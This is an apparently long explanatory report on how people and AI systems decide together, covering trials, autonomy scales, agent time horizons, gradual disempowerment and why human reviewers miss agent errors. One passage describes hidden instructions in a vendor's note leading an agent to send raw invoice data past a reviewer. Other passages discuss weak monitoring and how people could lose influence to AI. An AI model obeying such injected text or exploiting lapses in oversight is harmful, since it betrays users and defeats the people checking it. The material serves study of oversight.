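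Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect. It was therefore unclear whether newer systems would make better partners.

The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since done a similar review of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *AutoAnalysis* combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also tested the AI system by itself, and in these the pairs did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = -0.35). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to -0.20. The margins of error of the two reviews overlap, so joint work may not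 have got worse since 2023.

The newer analysis gives less support to the idea that pairs do well when the person is stronger than the AI system. Pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI system was stronger, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, a pair that beats the person does better than either alone, so the clear gains in the 2024 review may not carry over to generative AI.

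*AutoAnalysis* has its own weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Both reviews also use a demanding baseline, the score of whichever party did better alone. Researchers learn which party that was only after an experiment, and picking the higher of two noisy scores slightly overstates the baseline. These limitations don't make it likely that pairs usually beat the better party.

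### When an override makes the result more accurate

Some simple algebra shows why a competent reviewer can make a good machine worse. Let a be the probability that the machine's decision is right. The reviewer corrects a share c of the machine's errors, and spoils a share f of its correct decisions by overriding them. The final decision is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

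joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Review adds (1 − a)c to the machine's accuracy and takes away af. It therefore helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, or

c / f > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions the machine makes for each error. A reviewer must be more likely to override an error than a correct decision by at least that factor.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors (c = 0.5) and spoils one in twenty of its correct decisions (f = 0.05). She is then ten times as likely to override an error as a correct decision. A machine that is 90% accurate makes nine correct decisions for each error, so she must be more than nine times as likely to override an error for her review to improve accuracy, and she just meets that condition. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 of the machine's 100 errors and spoils 45 of its 900 correct decisions, which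 raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5%.

If the machine is 98% accurate, it makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. The same reviewer now corrects 10 of those errors but wrongly overturns 49 of the 980 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 98% to 94.1%. Her skill has not changed, but she has fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to overturn. Her review lowers accuracy once the machine is more than about 91% accurate.

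In the bird experiment, the machine alone was right in 73 of every 100 cases, and the person and machine together were right in 90. Participants must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the machine's 27 errors, plus one more for each correct answer they changed to a wrong one. In the hotel-review experiment, participants changed more correct answers to wrong ones than they corrected errors, a difference of four in every 100 cases.

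A real reviewer's c and f can change. Someone who learns that a machine is rarely wrong may override it less often, which spoils fewer correct decisions but lets more errors through. An organisation cannot assume that the rates it measured with last year's software still hold, especially because people miss errors for reasons that have little to do with competence.

The value of c depends on whether the person tends to be right when the machine is wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions under which a pair provably does better than either party alone. Accuracy is not enough to guarantee this, because the correlation between their errors also matters. A less accurate reviewer who makes different mistakes from the machine may correct far more than a highly skilled one who makes the same mistakes. On several real-world forecasting tasks, current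 models did not meet the conditions, and prompts meant to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

### When some errors are worse than others

The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad. Let K be the average harm of the machine errors that the reviewer corrects, and L the average harm of the errors that she introduces. Review then reduces total harm only if

c / f > (a / (1 − a)) × (L / K)

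A reviewer who makes an agency less accurate can still reduce total harm if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the software that is 98% accurate errs only by refusing benefits to people who are entitled to them, and the reviewer errs only by paying people who are not. Suppose also that a wrongful payment does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does ten. Without review, 1,000 cases contain 20 wrongful refusals, with a total harm of 200 units. With review, they contain 10 wrongful refusals and 49 wrongful payments, with a total harm of 149 units. Review reduces total harm whenever a wrongful refusal is more than 4.9 times as harmful as a wrongful payment.

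A reviewer can also improve accuracy while increasing total harm. With the machine that is 90% accurate, the reviewer corrected 50 errors and introduced 45. If the errors she introduces are twice as harmful as those she corrects, she prevents 50 units of harm and causes 90. An agency therefore needs to know how many errors of each kind its reviewers correct and introduce, and it has to decide how bad each kind is.

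### Radiologists with AI predictions

Radiology is a good test of joint decisions because radiologists often know things about the patient that an image classifier does not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each reading, the radiologist was given the AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Each radiologist gave a probability for each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Recording the probability and the decision lets researchers separate how likely a radiologist thinks a disease is from how much she fears missing it.

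Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every reading with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the system's predictions and the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so combining the two could have improved accuracy.

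The radiologists did not achieve that gain. When they saw the AI predictions, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to the system's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. The average effect of the AI predictions combines gains and losses. The predictions improved readings when the system was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when the system was uncertain. They also made radiologists who were unsure more accurate, and those who were already confident that the patient was healthy less accurate.

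More information should not make a perfectly rational person's decisions worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the evidence. They found that the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI predictions and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both were based on the same X-ray. If the same faint shadow influences both, a radiologist who takes the prediction as a second opinion counts the shadow twice. In the researchers' model, AI advice would still help if underweighting were the only error, but double counting can make a reading worse than it would have been with no advice.

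The AI system was a 2019 model, and a stronger one might give fewer uncertain predictions. The comparison may also have favoured people somewhat, because the five specialists saw the clinical history and the AI system did not. However, a better AI system would not by itself stop people from counting the same evidence twice.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the software flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Some still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted almost all of them.

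Fewer overrides could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the software, or that they were checking it less carefully. The study also looked at follow-up scans, taken within 30 days, of patients whom a radiologist had diagnosed with an embolism against the software's advice. In 54% of these scans, radiologist and software agreed that there was no embolism. Many of these overrides may have been mistakes, but treatment could also have cleared some of the blockages by then, and patients who have a second scan may not be typical.

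### Doctors with language models

Randomised trials have now tested doctors with large language models too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases in late 2023. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt the researchers had refined. The doctors received no such prompt, so some of the gap may come from how they used the model.

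The gains are larger in some later trials. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult cases. Participants in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, then saw suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance and could change their answers. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for participants without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

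The doctors resisted bad advice well. Of the 69 answers that were right at the start, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. They were less good at accepting correct advice. When the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor switched to the right diagnosis in 85 of 178 cases. Even before they saw any suggestion, the doctors in the AI group had done worse than the doctors without AI (25.4% against 37.2%). This might be chance, or people may try less hard when they know that help is coming.

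The way doctors and AI work together may explain some of the differences between trials. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested two collaborative workflows. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors scored 85% and 82% with these workflows, compared with 75% with conventional resources. AI alone did slightly better, at 90%. Bentegeac and colleagues also mention a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors first took a course on using AI. Those doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

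The table compares results from experiments that tested all three arrangements. The measures differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Reasoning about general medical cases | 74% | 76% | 92% | Goh and colleagues |
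| Diagnosis with two collaborative workflows | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | Everett and colleagues |
| Diagnosing difficult kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | Bentegeac and colleagues |

Only the bird experiment shows complementarity. Reviews of medical research also find it less often than one might hope. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone, though they regard the evidence as highly uncertain. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians and AI together beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. The pairs did better when clinicians considered the AI output alongside their own assessment than when one finished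 its part and handed over to the other.

Language models can also help with decisions that have no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on an expert scoring guide but took about two minutes longer per case. This is augmentation, and it fits the 2024 meta-analysis's finding that open-ended work suits pairs better than fixed choices do.

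All of these trials used written cases, in which someone had already collected and organised the relevant facts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, either worked as usual or received automatic advice from a language model as they wrote up each visit.

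Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error was wide enough that AI may have had no effect. The officers with AI did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

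An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert. The panel considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6%. The officers had met the patients and may have known things that the panel did not, but the result resembles the kidney trial, where doctors did not use half of the useful suggestions. The Kenyan trial had no group treated by AI alone, so it cannot show whether the officers and the model together did better than the model alone would have.

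### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

These results suggest that having a person review every machine decision may be a poor use of both. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should assign X-rays if it cares about accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. In most cases the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and it was rarely a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists who could see the prediction.

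The earlier example shows why dividing cases can work. Suppose 16 of the 20 errors made by the 98% accurate machine fall among 100 cases that it marks as uncertain. If the reviewer sees only those 100, she corrects 8 errors and spoils about 4 correct decisions, so overall accuracy rises to about 98.4%, whereas reviewing all 1,000 cases reduced it to 94.1%. The gain depends on the machine marking the cases it is likely to get wrong, and on the reviewer being as accurate on those cases as on ordinary ones. Nobody would review the other four errors, which could be the most serious.

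There is some evidence that people do better than algorithms on certain cases. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), radiologists did not consistently beat eight leading algorithms on average at detecting atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, but they did better than all eight on a large subset of patients. Results were similar for two of the other four conditions tested. An average can therefore hide a group of patients who would be better off being assessed by a person.

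A person and a machine can also take different parts of a single case. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to give a clear result. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs that divided the labour did better, both compared with people alone and compared with whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers did not assign the division of labour at random, so experiments that used it may have differed in other ways.

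### What accuracy leaves out

Agencies and courts employ people for more than their accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this when they limit their conclusion to "the performance dimensions the researchers studied". Human decision-makers serve at least three other purposes that nearly all of these experiments leave out.

One reason to involve a person in a decision is to hear out the people it affects. A claimant may want to explain her situation to someone who can understand and act on it, even if the explanation does not change the outcome. Participants in most of the experiments judged images or written descriptions, so they had nobody to hear. Patients in the Kenyan trial were equally satisfied in both groups, but all of them saw a clinician, so the trial does not show how they would have felt without one. Hearing people out may also improve accuracy in ways that experiments with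 written cases do not measure. Goh and colleagues warn against using language models for diagnosis without a doctor, partly because their trial did not test interviewing patients or collecting data.

Legitimacy is another purpose. A decision is legitimate if whoever makes it has the right to do so, and a judge has that right because she was lawfully appointed, not because she predicts better than others. If only a person may rightly send someone to jail, a machine does not gain that authority by being more accurate. The experiments did not test legitimacy, and accuracy scores cannot measure it. But a person who approves whatever the machine suggests adds little legitimacy, and frequent errors can also weaken an institution's claim to be obeyed.

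Human decision-makers may also prevent rare disasters, such as a fault that wrongly stops payments to thousands of people. An experiment with a few hundred cases would almost certainly contain no such event. Even the trial in Kenya was too small to detect rare severe harms, and simulations suggested that finding modest differences in outcomes such as death or hospitalisation would take more than 100,000 patients. With the 98% accurate machine, the reviewer in the earlier example would add a net 3,900 errors in 100,000 cases, but she would still be worth having if she also prevented one disaster that did more harm than 3,900 ordinary errors. These experiments provide no evidence that people would notice such a fault in time.

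These are good reasons to keep people involved, but not all of them require a person to review every decision. An agency could have an official interview each claimant and add what she says to the file, let software decide the routine cases, and give a second official the power to change any result on appeal. The interview would be worth little if what the claimant said could not affect the decision. Someone would also have to look for faults across many cases, because an official who hears one appeal at a time could easily miss them.

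## How authority to decide passes from people to AI systems

An agency that lets software decide routine cases gives it authority that officials used to hold. The agency could instead let the software make suggestions, act once an official approves, or act unless an official objects. Engineers have ranked such arrangements on numbered scales since the 1970s, and these scales help show what a person can no longer do at each level.

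### Ten levels for a single choice

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978. They designed it for operating undersea equipment from a distance, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later reworded the ten levels, roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
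3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Some steps are larger than others. Moving from level 4 to level 5 saves the person some work without reducing her power to prevent the action. Level 6 moves her from in the loop to on the loop. From level 7 upward she cannot prevent the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she finds out.

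The scale suits a computer that makes one choice at a time. An AI agent may read a document, search a database, write a message and send money during one task, and it may need permission for only some of these actions.

### Paying an invoice at five levels of autonomy

The 2025 scale by Feng and colleagues ranks agents by the role left to the user. As the agent's autonomy increases, the user goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. Other scales use the same words differently. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the person and the agent leads, but *Defining AI Agents* describes a scale in which the consultant is an AI system that helps only when a person calls on it.

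Suppose a caterer sends a company an invoice for £4,800. Someone has to match it to an order, confirm that the food arrived, check the bank details, and decide what to do about a £300 surcharge that nobody agreed to. The table applies the five levels to this task.

| The clerk's role | What the agent does | What the clerk can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Finds the order when she asks, and may suggest a payment. | Everything, because the agent carries out nothing without her. |
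| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan that she can edit, then matches the documents while she phones the caterer about the surcharge. | Any step that is not yet complete. She can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3. Consultant | Runs the process and asks for her view on the surcharge. | The payment, if she pauses the agent in time. She can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
| 4. Approver | Settles the surcharge itself. It contacts her only if it gets stuck or needs her to sign off an action. | The actions that need her approval. Other payments go out without her. |
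| 5. Observer | Settles the surcharge, pays and keeps a log. | Only the whole agent, with an emergency off-switch. |

At level 4, the clerk's control depends mostly on rules she wrote beforehand. If she asked to approve payments above £5,000, the agent pays this invoice without her. A fraudster who had put his own bank details on it would get the money, unless she had also asked to approve any change of bank details. The agent could refer risky payments that her rules don't cover, but Feng and colleagues warn that agents may have difficulty identifying consequential actions.

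The off-switch at level 5 is a crude form of control, because the clerk cannot use it to stop one suspicious payment without also stopping payments to every other supplier, or to recover money that has already left the account. Some researchers want to ban level 5 agents. Feng and colleagues think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they see a case for level 5 where a person's involvement would make the result worse, or where the agent cannot affect anything outside a closed environment.

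A level on this scale does not show how much a person contributes. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something harmful after one careless click is about as dangerous as one that needs no click. They also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an invoice agent could be at level 4 even if the approver is software and no human sees the payment.

### How much autonomy a system could handle

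The scale describes the autonomy that designers give an agent. To find out how much autonomy an agent can handle, Feng and colleagues suggest first running it alone on a set of tasks. If it fell short of a chosen standard, a person would add approvals, then advice, then more active help, until it met the standard. The least help it needed would determine its level.

The most widely cited measure looks only at agents working alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls it the time horizon and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

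P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A 50% chance of success is far too low for many jobs. If β were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks.

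METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so the Opus 4.6 figure is the latest of these that can be treated as a measurement.

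The measure reached this limit because METR ran out of hard tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and the best models could already do many of them. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model fails very few, horizons of 20 and 60 hours fit the results almost equally well.

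In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. The models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

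The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

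Agents do less well in real work than these horizons might suggest. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring model training but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

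In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such company data that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do. This is too harsh, because METR itself warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. But he is right that a 12-hour horizon does not justify leaving an agent alone for 12 hours.

### How much autonomy people give it

The most detailed evidence on how much autonomy people actually give AI agents is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic analysed use of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models.

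By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

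The longest turns also got longer. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause. It fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday.

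Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which supports the inference for programming at Anthropic. Anthropic also contrasts the longest turns, in which the agent worked for about 42 minutes, with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable because METR's figure is the time a person would need.

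Data from one company's coding tool can show how its users changed their settings and habits over a few months, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Programmers can test code before releasing it and can usually undo a bad change, whereas a clerk cannot test a payment before making it. Anthropic makes the same point about law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output may take a lot of effort.

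Some of the difference between new and experienced users could reflect who kept using the tool rather than how people change with experience. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

### Are experienced users supervising better?

Interruptions rose along with auto-approval, so Anthropic interprets the change as a shift in how people oversee agents rather than as people giving up control. Its explanation is that new users check every action and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have learned when to step in. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises lawmakers against requiring approval of every action.

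A user who stops approving each step of an AI system's work could put the time she saves into better instructions and a careful check of the finished work. Older research on automation makes this plausible. Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. As Baum and colleagues explain, monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies.

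The reasons people gave for interrupting also partly fit this account. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, which has little to do with catching errors. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

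A higher rate of interruption is weak evidence of better supervision. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, and a turn with more actions gives the user more reasons to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as new users' turns, experienced users would have interrupted slightly less often per action. They may also have given the agent harder work, which would need more correction.

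The usage data show that people do not simply stop paying attention once they switch on auto-approval, but they cannot show whether the new way of supervising prevents more harm than the old one. The most important missing figure is the number of errors users missed, which nobody can work out from interruptions alone.

### Why people hand over more over time

People may give a system more authority without ever deciding to. Four pressures contribute to this, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

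Approving an agent's requests takes time, and more so as people delegate more work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's requests for permission. If each request took ten seconds to read, a user would spend about 17 minutes on 100 requests and refuse seven. OpenAI's median researcher now uses 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per day, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 46 hours of machine work, far more than one person could follow step by step.

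The pattern is similar for other companies' agents, where a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Long tasks have more steps to approve, so people may supervise them less closely even though more can go wrong. Anthropic found that its software often recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

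Uneventful use also builds trust. The gradual rise in auto-approval could reflect this, or it could reflect users discovering the setting. Some trust is reasonable, since each success is evidence that the system works, but a short record of success can't rule out rare failures. If an agent handles n separate invoices without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 correct payments, that is 1%, or 500 wrong payments a year for a company that handles 50,000 invoices a year. The rate could be higher still if some errors went unnoticed.

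Competition gives organisations a reason to remove approvals that they would prefer to keep. If two companies use agents and one checks every step, the other may finish sooner and win the customer. AI developers face this pressure especially strongly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes an 11-week METR investigation that found Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still controlled the work.

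Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for all leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. The call suggests that its supporters think a company that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage, but it does not prove that competition has already led any of them to remove a particular check.

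Finally, other systems can come to depend on machine speed. Suppose the caterer's software starts offering a discount for payment within a minute. The clerk can't review an invoice that fast, so she has to give up either the discount or the review. If the caterer then buys its supplies on the assumption of instant payment, requiring her approval again would disrupt its business as well as her employer's.

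There is little direct evidence of this kind of dependence, but OpenAI's survey of its research staff gives some idea of how attached people can become. OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These are hypothetical answers from people who build AI, so other workers might value agents much less.

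### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small, individually sensible steps, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

Their argument starts with why institutions serve people's interests. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but institutions also need people to do the work. Companies need employees, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can bargain, refuse or leave. If AI systems do more of this work at lower cost, institutions have less reason to consider people's wishes, even if the formal rules stay the same.

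Losses of human influence in one area could then speed up losses in another. For example, companies that depend little on human workers might use their wealth to shape politics, and politicians who depend little on human taxpayers might not resist. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and would amount to an existential catastrophe. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designer intends is not enough, because competition could still push all the designers towards replacing people.

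One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that the change may come slowly. The argument requires AI to replace people in most of the work that gives them influence, and Naam's evidence suggests that agents are much further from this than popular forecasts imply. The figures from OpenAI and Epoch AI support him for now. But slower progress would only delay the process, and OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

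A deeper disagreement is about where people's influence comes from. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them well because they vote and have legal rights. People who own property or shares can also have influence without working. If laws and ownership are enough, citizens could keep control of an economy that no longer needs their labour, and reliable AI advisers might help them defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, so their position does not show what would happen if institutions needed hardly anyone's. No society has been in that situation, so there is no historical evidence that could settle the question.

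Critics can also deny that the drift is inevitable. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so developers can choose less of it. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people in the AI debate have recently said they oppose handing the future over to AI. He agrees with them but expects very strong pressure towards a handover if anyone builds AI far more capable than people, and he objects that opposing a handover is not a plan to prevent one.

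The drift probably becomes harder to reverse the further it goes. The company in the invoice example could restore the clerk's approval tomorrow and accept slower payments. Doing so would be much harder if its suppliers relied on instant payment, its competitors had cut their prices, and none of its staff still knew how to check an invoice.

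## Why human reviewers miss the errors they are asked to catch

If the company in the invoice example restored the clerk's approval, it would still need to know whether she catches bad payments. To stop one, she has to notice something unusual about the request, understand what the payment would do, judge whether it is right, and step in before the money leaves the account. If she succeeded at each step 80% of the time, and the steps were independent, she would stop only about 41% of bad payments.

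### Noticing that something is wrong

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. In experiments he published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in equal steps, and had to press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events vigilance. Reviewing an agent's requests requires a lot of it, because a reviewer may see hundreds of routine requests between two bad ones.

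People can become less watchful when a machine helps them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both forms in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had only their instruments, while others also had an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though their reliable instruments contradicted the aid.

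When someone works with an AI coding agent, a passing automatic test can have the same effect as the aid's silence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check on two, and passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement on the other two. Although the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, the programmers fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result.

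A visible failure made programmers more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Advanced programmers caught more of the hidden defects than beginners did (57% versus 17%), while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

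### Understanding what the request would do

A reviewer who looks closely at a request may still be unable to tell what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the file contains. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

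Even an exact description of an action may leave out what makes it wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows where the file came from can see the problem.

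Researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A clerk acquires it as she handles an invoice herself, but has to reconstruct it if she only approves the payment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agents make reconstructing it especially difficult, because they produce long records, spread over several components, faster than anyone can read them.

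Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the malicious requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action approved 43%. A third group, who were also given the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, still approved 32.5%. Information missing from the prompt therefore caused many of the errors, but not all of them.

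### Judging the request independently

Permission prompts make anchoring bias likely because they always show the machine's answer first. The agent has already chosen an action, and the reviewer can only accept or refuse it. Doctors in the kidney trial may have resisted wrong suggestions so well because they committed to their own answers first, although the trial had no comparison group that saw the suggestions first.

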